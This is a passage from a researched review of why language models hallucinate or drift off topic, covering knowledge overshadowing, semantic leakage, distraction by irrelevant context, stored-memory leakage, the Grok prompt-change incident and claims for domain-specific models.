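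Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had already looked for such cases in OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights. OLMo's training text is public, so they could count how often each combination appears in it. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model correctly listed Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The count of zero is probably due to how they searched, since the model had learned about Li somewhere.

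A modest imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause a wrong answer. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein, although fewer than two affirmative statements were counted for each negative one.

Overshadowing differs from errors about facts that appear only once in training because it can affect a fact that appears thousands of times, if a competing fact appears much more often. For example, OLMo's training text mentioned male nurses 5,124 times and female nurses 112,177 times, and the model included a woman in its list of outstanding male nurses.

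### The log-linear law

To measure overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues compare two groups of true statements that share most of their words. In the North Korea example, the shared words are "A famous … in North Korea is", and the missing word might be "leader" in the common statements and "singer" in the rare ones. If the training text has m common statements and n rare ones, the relative popularity is

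P = m / n

They then measure how often the model gives the common answer to each question. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that it gives the common answer to the common question, where that answer is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives the same answer to the rare question, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

If a model answers "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of questions about the leader and to 45% of questions about the singer, R is 45% divided by 90%, or 0.5. Dividing by RR, here the 90%, corrects for models that never learned the common answer and so have little knowledge that could overshadow the rarer one.

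They also define a relative length, L, which is the number of tokens in the whole question divided by the number in the distinguishing part. They count six shared tokens in the North Korea question and one for "singer", so L is 7. With S for the number of weights in the model, the law has three parts:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript c are constants fitted to the results. Each time P doubles, R rises by the same amount. If R were 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 30% at 10 to 1, it would be 40% at 20 to 1. Doubling the length of the shared wording or the size of the model also raises R by a fixed amount. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because R has a practical ceiling of about 100%. In the 2024 experiments, Meta's Llama-2-7B reached that ceiling at a ratio of 100 to 1.

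Ordinary text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count, so Zhang and colleagues created their own training text. They combined random tokens from a model's vocabulary into meaningless statements that served as facts, then trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on them until the models stopped improving. The text contained no false statements, so the models couldn't have copied their errors from it. The researchers varied P from 2 to 100 with L fixed at 5, and L from 1 to 100 with P fixed at 5, and built 100 sets of statements for each setting.

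They then used the fitted lines to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on English sentences about made-up facts. In one set, five descriptions of different events have the answer "Dubai" and one has "Istanbul", and the model has to remember the exception. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

This is good evidence that imbalance alone can cause errors, but it doesn't reliably predict how a current chatbot will behave. Nothing in the event description indicates Istanbul rather than Dubai, so the model can only memorise the city. By contrast, a capable model can use the meaning of "singer" to rule out a politician. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the training data of models such as GPT-4o and can't precisely measure the popularity of real-world knowledge.

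The claim about size looks weakest. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average rate for the Pythia family of models rose only from 77% at 160 million weights to 82% at 2.8 billion, and almost all of that rise came with the last increase in size. The rates of about 90% at 7 billion came from Llama and Mistral models, which differ from Pythia in more than size. It would be rash to assume the trend continues in models many times larger, which now answer most expert questions correctly without documents.

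With GPT-4o, the researchers could change only the wording of a question. They said that a cat was dead when it was put in Schrödinger's box, then asked how likely it was to be alive when somebody opened the box. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a short version of the question. When a longer version added the usual radioactive material, it answered 50%, the well-known answer to the original puzzle. This fits the part of the law about length, but it is a single example.

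### What the decoding remedy gained

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no further training. CoDA, short for "Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge", changes how the software picks each token. It first hides one token of the question at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If hiding "singer" makes little difference, the model was probably ignoring the word. CoDA then scores each candidate token y by comparing its probability after the full question, X, with its probability after the question with the word hidden, X′:

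score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Here is how this might work for the North Korea question, with invented probabilities and each name treated as one token:

| Candidate | Full question | "Singer" hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| A North Korean singer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

Kim is still more probable, but CoDA picks the singer because that answer depends much more on the hidden word. CoDA chooses only among tokens at least 1% as probable as the most likely one. Without this limit, it could pick an absurd word because its probability had risen from one in a billion to one in a million.

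The advertised gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 percentage points on three tests are each the best of several results. The first three rows below show where these gains come from, and the last three show results on ordinary knowledge tests.

| Test | Model | Correct without CoDA | Correct with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.5% | 26.8% |
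| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| NaturalQuestions | Llama-2-7B | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 41.2% |

MemoTrap and NQ-Swap test faithfulness to the prompt more than factuality. In MemoTrap, the user might ask for a version of "Actions speak louder than words" that ends in "thoughts". NQ-Swap puts a wrong name into a document and scores the model on whether it repeats that name. CoDA clearly made the tested models follow the prompt more often, though they still failed most of the time. It helped little on factual questions, where the model may not have the right answer to recover.

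### Semantic leakage

Semantic leakage occurs when a word that shouldn't matter affects a model's answer. It is almost the reverse of overshadowing, in which the model neglects a word that matters. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the beginning "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued "school bus driver". The model gave "Stayin' Alive" as a doctor's favourite song, and it suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan.

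Sometimes a word from the prompt influences the answer through a different sense from the one intended. After a sentence in which a woman gave a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 made the envelopes for an invitation bright green. A remark about the Python language in an answer about python eggs would be a similar mistake. The word is in the prompt, but its link to the other subject comes from training.

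Gonen and colleagues score leakage by running each prompt with and without the irrelevant word. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the control prompt is "His favorite food is". Software then compares each answer with "koalas" for closeness in meaning. The pair scores 1 if the answer to the koala prompt is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The average over all pairs is the Leak-Rate. A model without leakage would score 50%, since either answer would be equally likely to be closer.

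The Leak-Rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that leaked. If half of a model's answers leaked and half of the rest counted as leaks by chance, its Leak-Rate would be 75%. The score also doesn't measure how bad the leakage is, because an answer with a faint connection to koalas counts as much as one about eating eucalyptus leaves.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts and tested 13 models from OpenAI and Meta, usually with ten answers per prompt at each of four levels of randomness. Average Leak-Rates ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%, depending on the model and on how the software measured similarity. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study judged a sample of the answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the Leak-Rate was 66.7% based on their judgements and 71% to 77% based on the software.

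Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, leaked more than the versions without that training. On one measure, the leakage rate for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five pairs of Llama models. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training favours answers that seem informative, such as "school bus driver" over the less specific "teacher". They left this reasonable guess for later work to test.

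The mere presence of a word in the prompt seems to be enough to cause leakage, even when the model has no reason to connect it to the person it is describing. Someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus, but one person's love of koalas says nothing about another person's favorite food. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested prompts about two different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Most of the models were small and open, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among them.

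Chen and colleagues found the same with stereotypes. In one test, the models had to guess the gender of a person walking past something associated with women, such as a cosmetics store. They answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the person was walking down the street.

Prompts like these leave room for unrelated associations to affect the output, because a sentence such as "He works as a" has no single right ending. A model that has learned the incubation time of python eggs should be less likely to drift off topic when asked for it. Leakage is more likely to matter when a user asks for a recommendation, an example or an explanation, because the model has to choose what to include. The experiments don't measure how often models put unrelated material into answers to factual questions.

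### Whether larger models leak more

Studies disagree on whether larger models are better at keeping subjects apart, partly because the studies count different things as leakage.

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Leakage mostly rose with size, but in several comparisons the 3-billion-weight model scored highest. That model tended to repeat details from the prompt. For example, after a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The smallest model leaked least because the prompt often had little effect on its output. Whether a house was charcoal black or emerald green, the model wrote that the woman in the next sentence saw a tree in the yard. Its low score is hardly an advantage, since relevant details would have just as little effect.

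In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) studied what they call expression leakage, in which the emotional tone of a prompt carries over into unrelated text that the model writes. They put a happy, neutral or sad sentence before an unrelated one and compared the results using a sentiment classifier, a program that rates text as positive, neutral or negative. For example, after "She received an angry phone call", a small Llama model wrote that a painting revealed a dark secret about the woman's husband. On hand-written prompts, the leakage rate of instruction-tuned Llama models fell from 73% at 1 billion weights to 65% at 8 billion, while the base versions stayed at about 74%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference.

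Köprü and colleagues also measured semantic leakage, and their results conflict with Smilga's on three models that both tested. For Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, Smilga's colour prompts gave Leak-Rates of 61%, 70% and 80% on one measure, and Köprü and colleagues' hand-written prompts gave 87%, 78% and 79%. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the prompts or the scoring. For instance, Smilga stopped each answer after ten tokens, while Köprü and colleagues let the models write up to 128 and scored the first sentence.

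They also found that instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It lowered the expression leakage of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 67% on the hand-written prompts, but raised it from 64% to 72% on the automatically generated ones.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A model acting as reader then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. None of the stories contained the secret word, but the word still influenced them. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

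Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, while the reader was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the reader was right 59% of the time at 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. By default, the same model wrote and read the stories. If the size comparison also worked this way, the small models may have hidden their secrets no better than the large ones, and scored lower only because they were poor readers.

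| Study | Sizes, in billions of weights | What counts as leakage | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilga | 0.5 to 7 | Closeness in meaning to an irrelevant word | Mostly rises, often with a peak at 3 |
| Köprü and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 | Tone of an irrelevant sentence | Falls in instruction-tuned models |
| Köprü and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 | Closeness in meaning to irrelevant text | Mostly falls |
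| Holtzman and West | 3 to 70 | A reader can match a secret word to a story | None at 3 and 8, strong from 12 |

The table doesn't show whether larger models do better. A sad sentence can make a story gloomier without changing its subject, and a story can reveal a secret through details too subtle to bother readers. A long story also gives a model far more chances to leak than a ten-token completion. Large models may well follow their context more closely, which would help them use relevant details but also make them more susceptible to irrelevant ones.

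Holtzman and West also tested seven leading models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. For five of them, the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right slightly less than half of the time, which suggests that the secret made related content less likely in their stories. Leakage disappeared in short jokes, partly because models repeated the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, told a stock joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Essays on a free choice of topic leaked clearly in only one of the five models tested. The essay's rigid form seems to leave less room for stray influences, and a factual answer may be closer to an essay than to a story.

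A subject that a model is told to avoid can still affect what it writes. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models seldom named a concept they were told to suppress, but their text was still closer to it in meaning than when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. When Holtzman and West gave models their strictest instructions to hide a secret word, most models wrote about subjects conspicuously far from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in lighthouses, but used a hospital waiting room when the secret word was "lighthouse".

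### How a model becomes fixed on one subject

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a deliberate and extreme case. Researchers had found a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, called a feature, that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They strengthened this feature and put the altered model online for 24 hours. It brought the bridge into most of its answers. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

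The researchers hadn't added anything to the prompt or trained the model on more text about bridges. The demonstration therefore shows that one overactive concept is enough to pull unrelated answers towards a subject. Ordinary off-topic remarks may have other causes, since nobody artificially strengthens a feature in a normal chatbot.

Training can produce a milder fixation by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which were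 therefore about 78 times as common per response as under the other settings.

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward, an automatic score for its answers. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same task. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without that personality. OpenAI thinks developers then spread the habit by using the model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

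This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and it reports increases in mentions of goblins without saying how common they were initially. But it is unusually direct evidence of a cause, because OpenAI could inspect both the reward and the training data. A goblin in a metaphor is a small intrusion compared with a paragraph on the wrong subject, so the case is more important for showing how the habit began in a setting that few people used and spread to the whole model.

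*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", which would include the goblins. Wu and colleagues warn that frequency alone doesn't make something a tic, since technical terms often need repeating. OpenAI had the same difficulty with mentions of frogs, most of which turned out to be relevant. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is hard to say whether such habits are becoming rarer.

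OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered mentions of them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt against mentioning goblins.

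## Unrelated content already in the prompt

A model computes each token from everything in its context, including text that has nothing to do with the question. In semantic leakage, a single unrelated word can affect the answer, but the context can also contain whole passages on other subjects. The user may have forgotten some of this text or never seen it.

### Stray sentences

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for $8 every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. In one test, the model applied the neighbour's 10 months to Maria and concluded that she spends $960.

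OpenAI's Codex, working step by step, solved 95% of the original problems, but its accuracy fell to 72.4% when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems correctly no matter which sentence they added. Accuracy was lower with sentences close to the subject of the problem (63.1%) than with plainly unrelated ones (80.7%), such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

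Tests like this one count wrong answers. They show that unrelated text affects the model, but a model that miscalculates the price of soap hasn't necessarily written anything off topic.

Codex is obsolete, and newer models that reason at length before answering do well on the same problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues therefore looked for distractions that still mislead newer models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). They told models "You have an apple and an orange", inserted up to five distracting passages, and asked how many fruits there were. When the passages contained irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right if it reasoned briefly, but only 85% to 90% of the time if it reasoned for longer. Snippets of Python code lowered its accuracy to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less when the passages contained probabilities.

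DeepSeek R1 had the most striking result. The researchers collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five passages of probabilities in the prompt, the shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and the longest about 30%. Longer reasoning may not have caused these errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may also write more. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall as reasoning increased, but Claude's still did.

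Passages about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The Python snippets were also unrelated to fruit, but they suggested ways of counting. The models seem to have been vulnerable to text they could use in the calculation, whatever its subject. Gema and colleagues also noticed that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, which is often sensible because people usually mention things for a reason.

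Some claims about the effect of stray sentences are exaggerated. In the abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) state that a remark about how much cats sleep more than doubles a model's chance of getting a maths problem wrong. Their results show no increase for DeepSeek R1 and a rise of about a quarter for a smaller model trained on its output. R1's errors did double when the added sentence was "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", but that sentence is relevant to the problem because it suggests an answer. The researchers had also used an automated search to find sentences that caused errors. With three of them combined, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%.

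Reasoning seems to help models resist distraction. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla with irrelevant details added. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, while one ordinary model lost almost 41. However, the reasoning models wrote about five times as many tokens. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractions also improved accuracy, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

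### Earlier turns of a conversation

People often ask a chatbot about several things in one conversation. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, called a change from one kind of task to another a task-switch. If the two tasks are different enough, the earlier turns shouldn't affect the new answer. To measure whether they do, the researchers took the answer that the model found most probable without any earlier turns, r*, and checked how much less probable it became with them:

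τ = E[log P(r* | u) − log P(r* | u, h)]

Here u is the new request, h is the earlier conversation, and E is the average over many conversations. τ is 0 if the earlier turns make no difference, and positive if they make the original answer less probable.

The table shows how much each model's accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions changed after six earlier turns, relative to its accuracy with none.

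| Subject of the earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |
| News summaries | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |

Most switches did harm, but Mistral did better at algebra after film reviews. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, which was 11 points for GPT-3.5 after news summaries. When the final task was to judge whether a film review was positive, almost all the changes were about 3% or less. Gupta and colleagues could not explain which switches do harm, and found only a weak link between the harm and how different the two tasks were.

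A high τ doesn't mean a worse answer either. Llama's highest value, 31.5, came after six algebra questions, with no switch to another task. The earlier turns had changed what the model wrote, but its accuracy barely changed.

The measured effect of a task switch also depends on the comparison. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends the idea to models that process images, compares a conversation that switches tasks with one that stays on the same task. Earlier examples of the same task often help, as they did for Mistral in the table, so this comparison can show a loss even when the model does no worse after the switch than it would in a new conversation.

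More recent reasoning models are still affected. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks from 11 datasets together with random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5. It lost only 1 to 2 points on the three datasets where models answer questions from documents, but it fell from 74.8 to 40.0 on a test of customer service for a shop, where the model has to use software tools over many steps. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost 6 to 16 points on the document questions.

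The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues highlight is a poor guide to the effect of changing the subject. It comes from a model with only 8 billion parameters, and from text written to resemble the question and mislead the model. They also averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when a single score is very low.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that unrelated philosophy in the prompt hardly affects how well a model counts fruit. The most likely explanation is that counting two fruits is so easy that only a very tempting distraction can cause a mistake. A long task with many steps gives an unrelated conversation more chances to interfere.

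Users can guard against this by starting a new conversation when the subject changes. Asking the model to concentrate is less reliable, since Lee and colleagues found that special prompts rarely helped and sometimes made results worse. They had more success with training that rewarded a model for both picking out the useful information and answering correctly. With random conversations in the context, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 34.8 to 40.8.

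### Stored memories

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can save facts about a user, such as a diet or a job, and add them to later conversations. Often the software puts the whole list of saved facts before the question. This lets a chatbot suggest vegetarian recipes without asking again, but it also means the prompt includes the user's diet when the question is about tax.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) study "cross-domain leakage", in which an irrelevant memory from one area of a user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. In one example, the stored memories mention that the user nearly drowned while scuba diving and now fears deep water. When the user asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration, models respond with warnings about the phobia. Using a memory from another area doesn't count as leakage if the memory is relevant,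 as an allergy would be to a question about a business lunch.

The test has 200 such questions, each with 4 to 16 memories. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scores the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most severe leakage and 3 or more counts as a failure. Each model answers every question three times and fails the question if any of the three answers fails.

The researchers tested 18 models, most of them from 2025. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with a median of 53%. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version leaked more than the ordinary version for Qwen3 but less for Kimi K2.

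Much of the headline figure comes from the rule about three answers. If only one answer per question is counted, the median is 28%. The judge also tends to be strict. In a check of 52 answers, the judge flagged 25 as failures and a person flagged 20, and both flagged the same 17. The judge's false alarms have a larger effect under the three-answer rule because it has three chances to find a failure.

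The researchers used an automated search to find questions that cause leakage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote combinations of memories and questions, and the software tested them on three models, then varied the combinations that produced the worst failures. Filtering with a second group of three models cut 875 candidates to 251, and people removed unnatural ones. The result is a stress test, so the 53% does not measure how often leakage happens in everyday use.

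In a control experiment, the researchers took 50 of the questions and replaced the memories with random ones from other samples. The tested models' failure rates fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%, which gives a rough idea of how much the search contributed. The lower rates still aren't everyday rates, because the questions came from the search, but they suggest that most memories do little harm to answers to most questions.

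A model could avoid leakage by ignoring every memory. To detect this, Pulipaka and colleagues added 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using what it knows about the user. A model fails one of these questions unless it uses all the relevant memories.

| Model | Leaked in a single answer | Leaked in at least one of three answers | Failed to use relevant memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
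| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o's low leakage looks less impressive because it also failed to use relevant memories in more than half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked fairly little and almost always used the memories it needed, which is the best evidence that a model can do both well.

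Some leaks occur because a memory happens to share wording with the user's request. One user asks for advice about a friend who has said "I just need some space to figure things out". The memories record a former partner saying the same words at the end of a relationship, and models treat the friend's words as equally final in their advice. In other leaks, the model applies the user's information to someone else, as when a user asks for a story and the model gives the main character the user's medical history.

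Pulipaka and colleagues placed some of the questions at the end of longer conversations, including some that had begun on an unrelated subject, and the leakage rates stayed broadly similar.

### Sorting memories by subject

The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried adding only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the failure rate on questions that needed memories rose from 20% to 97% because the filter had removed nearly everything useful. Asking another model to choose the memories was a better compromise. It cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised the other failure rate from 19% to 27%.

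*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) kept all the memories and used a model to sort them into groups such as health, employment and finance. The software put each group under its own heading, without changing the question or the wording of the memories. The researchers tested seven models on the PersistBench questions.

Using eleven fixed headings reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add headings, such as "family", reduced average leakage by 8.8 points from about 56%. Leakage fell in all seven models, and the failure rate on questions that needed memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Dividing each group into smaller ones reduced leakage less, by an average of 4.2 points.

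This gain is modest, since leakage remained at about 47%, but unusually, it didn't come at the expense of useful memories. When Hannoon and colleagues instead left out memories that weren't close enough to the question, leakage fell to 24.4%, but the failure rate on questions that needed memories rose to 71.3%. Headings help most when a memory clearly belongs to one area, and less when it spans several, such as an illness that led to someone losing their job. Sorting may also work better or worse for real users, who may accumulate hundreds of memories, far more than the 16 in the largest test samples.

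### Instructions the user can't see

Developers also add instructions to the context, usually without showing them to users. OpenAI used one to stop Codex from mentioning goblins, but such instructions can introduce a subject too.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Associated Press reported that most of the questions had nothing to do with the country. One exchange was about a streaming service going back to the name HBO, and others were about baseball or video games.

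xAI said in a statement the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies. xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

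This is the company's own explanation, but a prompt change explains the sudden start better than a habit learned in training, such as the goblins, would. A new line in a prompt can affect every conversation at once, and the company can remove it just as quickly. A user who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa can't remove it, and can't tell from the answer alone whether the cause is an instruction, a memory or the model's training.

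## The argument for domain-specific models

Companies that don't trust a general chatbot with medicine, law or banking can buy a specialised one. Sellers usually promise fewer invented facts and fewer off-topic answers. That is plausible, but it depends on what the seller has built and on how further training affects a model.

### Five products with one name

The most thorough way to specialise is to train a model from scratch on one field's text. PubMedBERT, which *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to check scientific claims, was trained this way on biomedical abstracts and papers. But it classifies text and doesn't write answers. A chatbot also has to learn ordinary language, and few fields have published enough text for that.

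Most developers therefore start from a general model. In continued pretraining, they train it further on a large body of the field's documents, as Alibaba did to make Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples. For *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about the software library Lamini.

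Two other kinds of product do not require changes to a model's weights. Legal research tools such as Lexis+ AI apply RAG to a collection of legal documents. Developers can also restrict the subjects a general model will discuss, for example by using Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit to stop a customer-service assistant from discussing the weather. These restrictions control which questions the assistant accepts, but an answer about a mortgage still comes from a model with all its general associations.

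*Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive* (2023), a survey, sorts methods for specializing a model by how much access they need to its internals. Buyers should ask which kind of method a product uses, because claims about what training adds to a model's weights don't apply to a product that uses the original weights.

### The case that FICO and Gartner make

FICO, the American company known for its credit scores, offers what it calls focused language models. Scott Zoldi, its chief analytics officer, argues in *Worried about Gen AI Hallucinations?* that most hallucinations arise in the pretraining data, and that the model draws on noise where the data barely cover a topic. He proposes a small model built on data chosen for one narrow field and then tuned for a single task. Each answer comes with a trust score, which measures how well the answer agrees with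 the field's "knowledge anchors", or facts the system treats as true.

Zoldi's post also advertises his talk at a FICO conference, and it gives no error rate for FICO's own models. Its main figures come from two Stanford studies of legal questions, in which general chatbots were wrong up to 82% of the time and tools made for lawyers 17% of the time. But those legal tools search document collections, a method that Zoldi warns can increase hallucination, so the comparison is poor evidence for training a model on law.

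The research and advisory firm Gartner makes a broader case in *Domain-Specific Language Models*, which promises "fewer hallucinations and lower risk" because training puts the field's knowledge into the model's parameters. Gartner predicts a $131 billion market for such models in 2035. It sells advice to the vendors it urges to enter this market, but it is franker than FICO about the drawbacks. It warns buyers about catastrophic forgetting and expects a specialised model to perform far below a large general one outside its own tasks.

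Neither company sets out its argument step by step. It seems to need four premises:

1. Models invent facts because they lack knowledge of the field.
2. Training on the field's text supplies that knowledge.
3. A narrower model has less unrelated material to bring into an answer.
4. The model loses nothing in training that cancels these gains.

### Whether missing knowledge is the cause

The proof by Kalai and colleagues confirms that missing knowledge is part of the cause. But a gap in knowledge leads to an invented fact only if the model answers instead of declining. Zoldi partly concedes this, since he also blames hallucination on models that lack the "self-restraint" to decline when they have little data.

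A specialised model needs that restraint as much as a general one. Its field also has rare facts, such as a drug reaction described in only one case report. Knowledge overshadowing can occur too, for example if medical text describes a common disease far more often than a rare one with similar symptoms.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

The most important experiment on adding knowledge is by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", with answers from Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 answers picked partly at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

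They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets, and maybe known if it was right with only some. It was weakly known if only the random answers were right. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts in the set were unknown, it performed best after five to ten passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point it got 43.0% of separate test questions right. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the set, but its test score had fallen to 38.8%.

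Training on one kind of fact at a time shows where the harm comes from:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 55.8% of the test questions about highly known facts correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Learning unknown facts about one subject, such as where places are, could also make the model worse at answering questions about another, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and found that test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned.

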